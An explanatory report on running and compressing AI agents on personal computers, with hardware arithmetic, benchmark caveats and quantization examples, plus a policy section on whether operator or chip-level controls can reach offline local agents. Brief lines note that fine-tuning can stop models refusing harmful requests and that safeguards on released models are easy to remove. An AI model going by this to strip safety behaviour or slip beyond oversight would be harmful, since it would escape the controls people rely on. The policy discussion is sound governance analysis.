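# Running and fine-tuning AI agents on personal computers, and whether hardware controls can reach them

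## What it means to run an agent on your own computer

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results and chooses its next step. Most people who use agents rent access to a model in a data centre owned by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and their own computer only sends and receives text. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and the smaller ones now fit on a gaming graphics card or a good laptop. Someone who downloads one can run an agent at home with no account, no fee per use and, after the download, no internet connection. Several proposals for limiting AI rely on someone other than the user being able to see or stop a computation, so they are hard to apply to local agents.

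### Models, parameters and tokens

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. To use the model, a program combines the input with the parameters, layer after layer, to predict what comes next. Text goes in and out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes Qwen3.8-27B, which will serve as an example. It has 27 billion parameters in 64 layers and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens.

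Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next, while its parameters stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. People fine-tune models to teach them a company's writing style or an obscure programming language, or to stop them from refusing harmful requests.

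An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, given enough hardware. The research group Epoch AI tracks these releases on its page *Open-weight models*, which puts the best of them about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. That figure doesn't measure what home computers can run, because the larger open models are far too big for most of them. Qwen's list of downloadable models includes one with 2.4 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,200 GB even after heavy compression.

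The full name of that model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, contains two sizes because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. This one uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion. A dense model, like Qwen3.8-27B, uses all of its parameters for every token. The mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not much storage, since the next token may need different parameters. A higher total parameter count also doesn't guarantee a better agent. Alibaba Cloud reported that the dense Qwen3.6-27B beat an earlier mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters on every major coding benchmark it ran, though often by no more than a few points.

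### How an agent fixes a failing test

The program around the model, which developers call the harness, supplies the tools, runs the loop and stores the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness inside Codex CLI, an open-source agent program from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine.

Suppose a user has a small program for a shop, and one of its automated tests fails. (An automated test is a bit of code that runs part of the program and checks the result.) The user types "fix the failing test". In a harness like Codex, the work might go like this:

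1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains general instructions, a description of each available tool, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder and finally the user's request.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. Instead of an answer, the model outputs a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text. This one names the command-line tool and the command that runs the tests.
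3. The harness runs the command and gets an error: the test expected a price of 90 and got 100. It adds the error to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
4. The model outputs a command that prints the file with the discount calculation. The harness runs it and adds the contents of the file to the prompt.
5. The model outputs a correction to one line. The harness changes the file, after asking the user for permission if the settings require that.
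6. The model outputs the test command again. The tests pass, and the harness adds this result too.
7. The model outputs an ordinary message saying that it has fixed the discount. Because the message contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user can type again.

In all of these steps, the model only produces text, and the harness acts on the computer in response. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model reasons about each step while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions.

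Fixing the shop program took four tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn, and the harness sends the history again with every call. If the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the prompt for the hundredth call is 208,000 tokens long. A model that started from scratch every time would have processed 10.9 million tokens across the hundred calls. Codex avoids most of this by adding new material only at the end, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The software that runs the model can then keep its earlier work in a store called the KV cache and process only what is new. In the example, that cuts the total to 208,000 tokens.

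Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both input and output. For Qwen3.8-27B it is 262,144 tokens without special settings, so the imaginary agent would nearly fill it after a hundred calls. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and carries on. On a personal machine, the history takes up memory on top of the model itself, so a computer that is fine for short chats may struggle with an agent.

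Moving all of this onto one's own computer takes little work. Codex normally sends its prompts to OpenAI, but Bolin explains that users can change the address in the settings to any server with the same interface. Qwen's instructions for its 27-billion-parameter model consist of one command to install a server program and another to start it. The model is then available at an address on the user's machine. The limits on what the agent may do are also local. In Codex, they are settings and program code on the user's disk, and the restrictions on its command-line tool do not apply to other tools that the user adds.

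### The kinds of personal machine

A personal machine here means a phone, laptop, desktop or workstation that an individual can buy and physically control. A rented server does not count, because its owner can inspect it or switch it off.

The models such a machine can run depend mostly on its memory. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published models. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces this to about 13.5 GB, with some loss of quality. The table shows roughly where the compressed version fits, with some room for the history and other overhead.

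| Kind of machine | Typical memory | Does a 4-bit model with 27 billion parameters fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and basic laptops | 8 to 16 GB, shared with everything else that is running | No, only much smaller models do |
| Gaming graphics cards | 8 to 32 GB on the card itself | Yes, on cards with about 24 GB or more |
| Unified-memory laptops | 16 to 128 GB | Yes, from about 32 GB |
| Large-memory desktops | About 128 GB to several hundred | Easily, and so does the 16-bit version |
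| A few linked machines | The sum of their memories | Yes, but people link machines to run much larger models |

Unified memory is one pool that the processor and the graphics unit share, as in Apple's computers. In an ordinary gaming PC, the graphics card has its own memory, which is fast but small. This is why a laptop with unified memory can sometimes hold a model that a powerful gaming card cannot, though it may run the model too slowly to be useful.

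### What counts as a capable agent

A model can be good at answering questions and still be a poor agent. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish a task of 50 steps only about 36% of the time. Real agents do recover from some of their mistakes, but long tasks are still where weak ones fail. So "capable" should mean good performance on tasks that take many tool calls. Four benchmarks, all of them about software or command-line work, come up most often:

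- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python projects. The score is the percentage for which the model's change to the code passes all the tests, which the model does not get to see.
- SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 harder problems, 731 of them public, and its score also counts problems solved. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, report that the reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average.
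- Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks in the versions that matter most here. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the tests look at the state in which the agent leaves the system, and the score is the share of tasks resolved.
- DeepSWE has 113 long tasks that its makers wrote from scratch. Epoch AI reports the share of attempts that pass a check of how the finished program behaves, with four attempts at each task.

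These scores need to be read with caution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, which means it had seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

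Terminal-Bench (2026) had similar trouble and fixed 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1. The score of one pairing of harness and model rose 12.1% as a result. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, particularly if they were tested on different versions of the benchmark or in different harnesses.

Comparisons are more reliable when models run the same tasks in the same harness, but the results still depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Qwen ran its 3.6 and 3.8 models, both with 27 billion parameters, in the same harness. The newer model scored 61.7% against the older model's 53.5% on a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, and 42.2% against 13.3% on DeepSWE. Someone who looked only at SWE-bench Pro, the older benchmark, would have missed most of the improvement on long tasks.

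### Why this matters for rules about tools and agents

Some people want rules that allow AI tools but restrict autonomous agents, or at least the most powerful ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such rules in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would ban building them for now. He would allow "Tool AI", meaning systems with only one of these features, or two if carefully managed. People would stay closely involved in what these tools do, and any autonomy would have guaranteed limits. Aguirre also wants caps on computing power, enforced "through law and hardware".

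Aguirre probably doesn't want to ban coding agents that run on a gaming graphics card, but they show the problem with any rule based on autonomy. The same downloaded model can answer one question at a time or, with a harness, work through a long task by itself. A harness is ordinary software that a programmer can write or copy in an afternoon.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and argues that an agent's capability lies as much in the software around the model as in the model. That seems a little too strong. The two Qwen models' DeepSWE scores differ by a factor of three in the same harness, so the model clearly matters a great deal. A regulator could try to act on the model instead, but would have to do so before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks after release as irreversible and the safeguards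 on released models as relatively easy to remove. Aguirre agrees that users can probably remove them, and therefore wants strong restrictions on which models developers may publish.

Hosted agents are much easier to regulate because they have an operator who can keep records, check who its customers are, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw a model. A government can identify and fine an operator that fails to act. Even so, current rules mostly do not focus on how hosted agents are run. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a threshold that does not count inference. Ansari reviews twenty ways to govern inference and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But these assessments rely on evidence from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats local use of open-weight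 models as a gap in the coverage.

If there is no operator, the machine is one of the few places left to put a control. The control would have to work without a network, since many agent tasks don't need one. On DeepSWE, for example, agents work without internet access. Some researchers have proposed chips that can report, limit or block certain computations. Whether this could restrict local agents depends on how much hardware a capable agent needs, and on whether controls built into hardware can reach a computer that its user owns and can keep offline. If a capable agent needed a rack of data-centre chips, a government could concentrate on a small number of buyers, but if a gaming card is enough, the controls would have to cover a consumer product that millions of people already have at home.

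## What decides whether a model fits and how fast it runs

To run a model, a gaming card needs enough memory for the model's weights and for the record of what the agent has done so far. Its speed depends on how quickly it can read numbers from memory and how quickly it can multiply them. For a dense model, a few figures from the model's documentation and the card's specification usually give an estimate within a factor of two.

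The example here is Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090, a high-end NVIDIA gaming card. NVIDIA lists 32 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, the fastest rate at which the chip can read that memory.

### Room for the weights

The memory that the weights take up is:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB, as mentioned earlier. Real "4-bit" files are larger because their makers leave some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The recommended 4-bit version in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* is 17.77 GB, and a similar file in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B MP GGUF* is 16.8 GB. The calculations below use 17 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter.

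Memory makers count a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, so the card's 32 GB is about 34.4 GB in the decimal units used for file sizes. That leaves a little over 17 GB once the weights are loaded.

### Room for the history

Most of the remaining space goes to the KV cache. When a model reads a token, each layer with full attention computes a key and a value for it. These are lists of numbers that later tokens use to look back: the key helps to decide whether the earlier token is relevant, and the value carries its content. The cache holds all of these lists, and its size is:

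cache per token = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The factor of 2 is for the key and the value. KV heads are the separate key-value pairs in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8-27B has 4 KV heads of dimension 256, and only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB, across those 16 layers.

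That is small for a model of this size. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model with less than a third of the parameters, needs 128 KiB per token, and *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives about 500 KB for the 405-billion-parameter version. But agents accumulate a lot of tokens:

| Tokens in the history | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache | 16-bit cache if all 64 layers kept one |
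|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 2.1 GB | 1.1 GB | 8.6 GB |
| 131,072 | 8.6 GB | 4.3 GB | 34.4 GB |
| 262,144 (the full window) | 17.2 GB | 8.6 GB | 68.7 GB |

At the full context window, the 16-bit cache is as large as the weights. Together they take up 34.2 GB, which would leave 0.2 GB on the card. The program running the model needs more than that for intermediate results, and the display uses some too, so the full context does not fit in practice.

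If 3 GB goes to these other uses, 14.4 GB remains for the cache, enough for about 220,000 tokens. The imaginary agent that started with 10,000 tokens and added 2,000 per step could make its hundred calls with little room to spare. If all 64 layers needed a cache, it would run out of room after 23 calls. By the same calculation, a 24 GB card would have room for about 88,000 tokens.

### How fast the model writes

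Writing a token requires nearly all of a dense model's weights. The RTX 5090 has about 100 MB of fast cache on the chip itself, far too little to hold 17 GB, so it has to read the weights from the card's memory again for every token. This sets a ceiling on decoding speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

For the example, 1,792 ÷ 17 gives about 105 tokens per second. Arithmetic hardly affects this speed, because reading the weights takes 9.5 milliseconds per token and the multiplications would take only about 0.3 milliseconds at the card's peak 16-bit rate.

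The same division works for other machines. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) applies it to a 70-billion-parameter model with 38 GB of weights on an Apple M4 Max, which has a bandwidth of 400 GB/s, and gets 10 to 11 tokens per second. Qwen3.8-27B would reach at most about 24 tokens per second on that machine, which has less than a quarter of the gaming card's bandwidth.

Real programs fall somewhat short of the ceiling. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) finds that three inference programs on an RTX 5090 reach 73% to 75% of it when generating long outputs, which would be just under 80 tokens per second in the example. In the closest direct test, gittensor-model-hub measured 80.6 tokens per second with *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, its own 4-bit version of the model, made for this card.

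However, that version is larger than 17 GB. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* lists the weights at 18.77 GiB (about 20.2 GB), which gives a ceiling of 89 tokens per second. About 2.5 GB of the weights is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model reads only one row at a time. Excluding the table, the ceiling is about 102 tokens per second, and the measured speed is 79% of that.

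Software can matter more than these details. Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* reports 52.1 tokens per second for the previous Qwen model, run at about 5 bits on the same kind of card with a different program.

A long history also slows the model, because the chip has to read the cache along with the weights. With the full window and an 8-bit cache, the ceiling in the example drops from 105 to 70 tokens per second. In gittensor-model-hub's test, the speed fell from 80.6 to 74.3 tokens per second at about 61,000 tokens, close to the 72 expected from the extra reading.

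Data-centre chips have much more bandwidth, but a single user uses a smaller share of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tests a 7-billion-parameter model on several NVIDIA chips and finds that the modest L4 reaches 79% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100 reaches only 27%. On the H100, the fixed delay in launching each small piece of work takes up much of the time.

Data centres make up for this by serving many users at once, since reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. This also works at home. gittensor-model-hub ran 16 short requests at once and got 1,029 tokens per second in total, with each request only about 15% slower than when it ran alone. So one gaming card can run several agents, as long as their histories fit together in its memory.

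### How fast the model reads

Prefill works differently because all the tokens of a prompt are available at the start. The chip can read a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic becomes the limit. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives:

prefill operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Qwen3.8-27B needs 54 billion operations per token. NVIDIA gives the RTX 5090's peak rate as 209.5 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, 419 trillion for 8-bit numbers and 1,676 trillion for 4-bit numbers, all with 32-bit running totals. Dividing these rates by 54 billion gives ceilings of about 3,900, 7,800 and 31,000 tokens per second. The ceiling that applies depends on the format the program multiplies in, and many programs store weights in 4 bits but unpack them to a larger format before multiplying.

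The formula works well for short prompts but underestimates the processing time for long ones. In gittensor-model-hub's test, which did use 4-bit arithmetic for most of the weights, a prompt with about four times as many tokens took the card more than ten times as long to process (90.3 seconds for 242,686 tokens, compared with 8.5 seconds for 61,775).

The cause is attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of operations grows with the square of the prompt's length. For the longest prompt, the 16 full-attention layers perform about 12 quadrillion operations for these comparisons, nearly as many as the 13 quadrillion included in the formula. If the comparisons run at the 16-bit rate, they take at least 55 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for the rest.

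### Why agents are harder to run than chatbots

A chatbot on this card takes a fraction of a second to process a question and a few seconds to write the answer. *CacheWise* (2026) compares records of coding agents with ordinary chat and finds that agents take far more turns. Without cache reuse, agents would also process about 21 times as many input tokens per output token as chatbots do.

The cache saves a great deal of processing because so little of each prompt is new. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports that histories grow to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens while each turn adds only a few hundred, and that servers can take more than 95% of the input from the cache. With this much reuse, writing tokens again takes most of the time. In the coding-agent records that *Coda* (2026) analyses, steps that only write tokens take up 79% of the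 model's running time.

Suppose an agent takes 40 turns, starting with a 10,000-token prompt and adding 2,000 tokens each turn, 500 written by the model and the rest returned by tools. That is more text per turn than in the records above, but plausible for an agent that reads whole files. The last prompt is 88,000 tokens long. If the software reuses the cache, it processes each token about once, but if it starts over every turn, it processes 1.96 million tokens in total.

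The table applies this to the RTX 5090, using the speeds from gittensor-model-hub, and to a much cheaper 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. For the 5060 Ti, AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* reports a user's test in which a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model generated 44 tokens per second and processed a 100,000-token prompt at 1,154 tokens per second. The table's times exclude how long tools take to run, which could be minutes for a test suite.

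| Part of the 40-turn task | RTX 5090, Qwen3.8-27B | RTX 5060 Ti, 35B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 20,000 tokens | 4.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Reading, with reuse | 0.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Reading, without reuse | 4.4 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Total with reuse | about 5 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| Total without reuse | about 9 minutes | about 36 minutes |

Losing the cache roughly doubles the time on the faster card and quadruples it on the cheaper one. That fourfold estimate is probably a little high, because shorter prompts usually go faster. Either card could finish the task within a lunch break.

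How much the model writes is the most uncertain part. Qwen3.8-27B reasons in text before it acts, and if it wrote 2,000 tokens per turn instead of 500, the writing alone would take about 18 minutes on the RTX 5090. Telling it to reason less may not help, since Qwen warns that lower effort can lead to more failures and retries, which make the whole task longer.

Reuse can also fail if the harness shortens the history or deletes old reasoning, because the software must then read everything after the change again. Qwen keeps earlier reasoning in the history by default, partly to avoid this.

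Running out of memory has a similar effect. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that when servers had too many long histories to fit in memory, the share of input read from the cache fell from about 98% to between 16% and 26%. Someone who switches between two agents on one card could have the same problem.

Keeping the cache saves a lot of time, even on a laptop. Honavar and GVSL (2026) tested this in *QKVShare* with an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The model took 1,030 milliseconds to produce its first new token when it had to reread a 3,877-token history, but 27 milliseconds when the program restored a saved cache. They ran each test only twice, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

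### Mixture-of-experts models and ordinary memory

Only a mixture-of-experts model's active parameters count towards its decoding and prefill speed. Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion parameters per token. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 17.5 GB, about the same as the example file, but the chip reads only about 1.5 GB of weights for each token. An RTX 5090's memory bandwidth therefore limits decoding to nearly 1,200 tokens per second.

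No measured speed comes close to that. In *267 tok/s local inference on RTX 5090*, the blogger gen measured 171 tokens per second with standard settings, which is still about twice the speed of the dense model. With so little data to read at each step, fixed overhead probably takes up most of the time, as it does on the H100.

The bigger advantage is that much of the model can sit outside the graphics card. A dense model runs slowly this way. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) ran a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, but about a quarter of the model didn't fit on the card and stayed in the computer's ordinary memory. The speed dropped to between 2 and 4 tokens per second, because generating each token used that quarter too.

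A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its experts, the blocks of weights that make up most of the file. A user can therefore keep the attention layers and the cache on the graphics card and put the experts in ordinary memory, where the main processor handles them. Desktop memory might deliver 80 GB/s, which would allow about 53 tokens per second even if all 1.5 GB of active weights had to be read from it for each token.

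Measurements are in the same range. Techyon describes a test in which Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model wrote about 56 tokens per second on a 16 GB RTX 5080 with 128 GB of ordinary memory and a context of 128,000 tokens. The RTX 5060 Ti in the table above reached 44. At 4 bits, the model and its cache are too large for a 16 GB card, so part of them must have been in ordinary memory in both tests, although neither report gives the split.

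So a card's memory no longer firmly limits the size of the model it can run. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) presents an 80-billion-parameter model for coding agents and local use that activates only 3 billion parameters. At 4 bits it would take up about 40 GB, too much for any gaming card, but it reads no more weights per token than the 35-billion-parameter model.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is larger still, with 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active, plus some large lookup tables, according to the cloud company Vultr. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* offers a heavily compressed version that loses some accuracy but runs in 75 GB of ordinary memory without a graphics card.

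### Shrinking the cache

In Qwen3.8-27B, the 48 layers without full attention use a form of linear attention. Each of these layers keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it as new tokens arrive, instead of storing a key and a value for every token. Based on the dimensions on the model card, the 48 summaries should take up 75 to 150 MB in total, whether the history has 1,000 tokens or 250,000. A full cache in those layers would need 51.5 GB at the full context window.

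Linear attention also saves time. If all 64 layers compared every token with all the earlier ones, the comparisons in the 242,686-token prompt would take at least 220 seconds instead of 55. But a fixed summary can lose details, such as the exact name of a variable from 100,000 tokens ago. The 16 full-attention layers are there to look up such details.

The summaries also complicate reuse. Software can cut a KV cache back to an earlier point by dropping the last entries, but it can't undo updates to a summary, so it has to save copies along the way. Each simultaneous request also needs its own summaries. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* reports a test on two 24 GB cards in which the cache's capacity fell from 697,368 tokens to 32,516 when the user set up the server for eight simultaneous requests instead of one. The cache lost far more memory than eight sets of summaries should need, so the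 software was probably reserving a lot of memory for spare copies.

Another option is to store each key and value in fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 16, the cache takes 32 KiB per token and the full window needs 8.6 GB, which easily fits beside the 17 GB file. gittensor-model-hub used an 8-bit cache with its larger version of the model. The card then had room for 275,941 tokens, slightly more than the full window, when the server could use 97% of the card's memory, but only about 205,000 when it could use 90%.

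The effect of a smaller cache on quality is less clear. Honavar and GVSL passed a cache between several copies of a model that worked on 150 school maths problems. With a 4-bit cache, the model got 82.0% right after two handoffs, 69.3% after four and 76.7% after five, compared with 81.3%, 75.3% and 72.7% with a 16-bit cache. These differences look mostly like noise, and maths problems of a few sentences are a poor test of whether an agent can find one line in a very long history.

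### Writing several tokens per reading

Speculative decoding gets around the bandwidth limit by using the arithmetic units that decoding leaves idle. A small, fast drafter guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt, and keeps those before the first mistake. It reads its weights only once for the whole group, so each correct guess adds almost no time. The drafter affects the speed but not the output, because the main model checks every guess.

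Some models come with a drafter built in. In multi-token prediction (MTP), developers train an extra part of the model to predict tokens further ahead, as Qwen did for Qwen3.8-27B. In gittensor-model-hub's test on 240 prompts, this part raised the speed on an RTX 5090 from 82 to 137 tokens per second. A separate drafter that the publisher trained for the purpose reached 156 tokens per second. This was well above the ceiling of 105 because the model kept an average of 2.9 tokens per pass.

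Agents may benefit more than chatbots, since tool calls have a fixed format and are easy to guess. The same drafter averaged 3.8 tokens per pass in tool-calling tests and 2.5 in chat.

Other users have had mixed results. *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE* reports that MTP raised the speed of Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model from 98 to 144 tokens per second on a 16 GB card but made the dense 27-billion-parameter model 42% slower. Techyon found that MTP slowed the 35-billion-parameter model by 23% on another 16 GB card and made no difference at long context. The user gen went from 171 to 267 tokens per second with that model but also changed programs, so MTP may not account for the whole increase.

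gen suspects that mixture-of-experts models suit speculative decoding especially well because they leave more arithmetic capacity unused. There is a reason to expect the opposite, though: different guesses may need different experts, so checking them together requires more reading. The software is also new, and a few months can change the result.

A drafter needs memory too, which is a problem on a card that is already nearly full. With its separate drafter, gittensor-model-hub could fit a context of only about 116,000 tokens on the RTX 5090, compared with the full 262,144 without it. The owner of a single card has to choose between nearly twice the writing speed and more than twice the context, and the longer context may well be more useful for an agent on a long task.

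## How quantization and other compression shrink a model

The 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B in the examples above has the same number of parameters as the 54 GB original but stores each one less precisely. This is called quantization, and it slightly changes almost everything the model computes. It is hard to tell whether these changes matter for an agent, which can recover from some mistakes and repeat others.

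### Rounding four weights by hand

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few levels. To store weights in 4 bits, a program divides them into small groups and does the following for each group:

1. It divides the largest absolute value in the group by 8. The result is the group's scale, which is the distance between neighbouring levels.
2. It divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number from −8 to 7. There are sixteen such numbers, as many as 4 bits can tell apart.
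3. It stores the whole numbers and the scale.

When the model runs, the program multiplies each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, give the formula for any number of bits:

restored weight = scale × round(weight ÷ scale), where scale = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

Take a group of four weights: 0.34, −0.80, 0.06 and 0.52. The largest absolute value is 0.80, so the scale is 0.10.

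| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 3.4 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| −0.80 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| 0.52 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

Each error is at most half a step, but the smallest weight still grew by two-thirds. One unusually large weight makes the errors much larger. If the group had also contained a weight of −8, the scale would have been 1, and the four weights would have come back as 0, −1, 0 and 1.

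Smaller groups limit this damage, but each group needs its own scale, which takes up space:

true bits per weight = bits per stored number + bits per scale ÷ weights per group

The example stores a 16-bit scale for only four weights, so it uses 4 + 16 ÷ 4 = 8 bits per weight and saves only half the space. Groups of 32 weights reduce the total to 4.5 bits per weight, and groups of 128 reduce it to 4.125. Some formats also store an offset for each group, in case its weights are not centred on zero.

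### What GPTQ and AWQ add

Plain rounding treats each weight separately, but the goal is to preserve the output of the whole layer, which multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, run sample text through the model to see what inputs each layer receives.

GPTQ makes rounding errors offset each other. In the example, the first weight was rounded from 0.34 to 0.30. If the first and fourth inputs are nearly always equal, GPTQ adds the missing 0.04 to the fourth weight before rounding it. This raises the fourth weight from 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.60 instead of 0.50. The two weights then total 0.90, which is closer to the original 0.86 than the 0.80 from plain rounding.

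*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a model's weights one layer at a time. Within each layer, it rounds one column of weights, then adjusts the columns not yet rounded to keep the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs as small as possible. Rounding a 175-billion-parameter model this way took about four hours on one data-centre chip. *G²PTQ* (2026) calls GPTQ and its variants the de facto standard, but notes that they mostly correct errors within one layer and don't consider the effect on the model's final output.

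AWQ protects the weights that matter most. Lin and colleagues compressed a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Plain rounding raised the perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest inputs at 16 bits brought it down to 11.39, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights hardly helped.

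Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit numbers is awkward for hardware, so AWQ gets a similar effect by scaling. Suppose the third input in the example is usually about 10. The rounding error of 0.04 then changes the output by 0.4. AWQ might double the weight to 0.12 and halve the input to 5. The weight still rounds to 0.10, but the error is now 0.02 and is multiplied by 5, so the output is off by only 0.1. Too much scaling can make the enlarged weight the largest in its group, which forces the others onto coarser levels. Lin and colleagues therefore search for the best scaling factors, and in their test this did as well as keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits.

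Lin and colleagues also argue that GPTQ can fit the sample text too closely and do worse on other kinds of text. The difference seems small in practice. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods at 4 bits on four sizes of a reasoning model, and each did better on two sizes.

### Files with more than one precision

People who run models at home often use GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. A GGUF file contains the whole model, including its vocabulary, and can store different parts at different precisions. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common layouts. Q8_0 stores weights in 8 bits and adds one scale for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 8.5 bits per weight. Q4_K_M stores most of the model in 4 bits but keeps some attention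 and feed-forward weights in 6 bits.

With the scales and offsets included, the Q4_K_M file in the study used 4.88 bits per weight and was about 30% the size of the 16-bit original. At that rate, Qwen3.8-27B would take up about 16.5 GB, close to the size of the example file.

### Four-bit number formats, and training in them

Some formats space the levels unevenly. MXFP4 and NVFP4 use 4-bit floating-point numbers, whose possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

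MXFP4 and NVFP4 scale weights differently, as NVIDIA explains in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). MXFP4 stores one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight, and each scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight, and its scales can also take values between powers of two. It also has one overall scale for each matrix, which takes up almost no space. NVIDIA's recent chips can multiply numbers in either format directly.

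If the four weights from the example belonged to a block whose largest absolute value is 0.80, they would come back roughly like this:

| Original weight | Evenly spaced levels | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.80 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

MXFP4 rounds the smallest weight here, 0.06, to zero. Its scale must be a power of two, so that scale rounds up to 0.25, and 0.06 is then closer to zero than to any other level.

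Anyone can convert a finished model to these formats, as with the NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B that gittensor-model-hub tested. A developer can also use them during training. The training program then rounds the weights, the layer inputs and the gradients (which indicate how to change each weight) to 4 bits before the large multiplications, and applies the resulting changes to a 32-bit master copy of the weights. This lets the model adapt to the rounding throughout training, whereas GPTQ and AWQ have to correct for rounding errors afterwards, using a small sample of text.

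NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens and needed several precautions to keep training stable. It left about 16% of the linear layers at 16 bits and used a mathematical transform to spread out unusually large values. It also rounded gradients up or down at random, so that a value 30% of the way to the next level is rounded up 30% of the time. This preserves small changes on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always discard them.

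The model trained in 4 bits scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. On coding it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap NVIDIA suspects is noise. These results are good evidence that a developer can save money by training in 4 bits, but weak evidence about what a user loses by running the model in 4 bits, because NVIDIA ran the tests in 16 bits.

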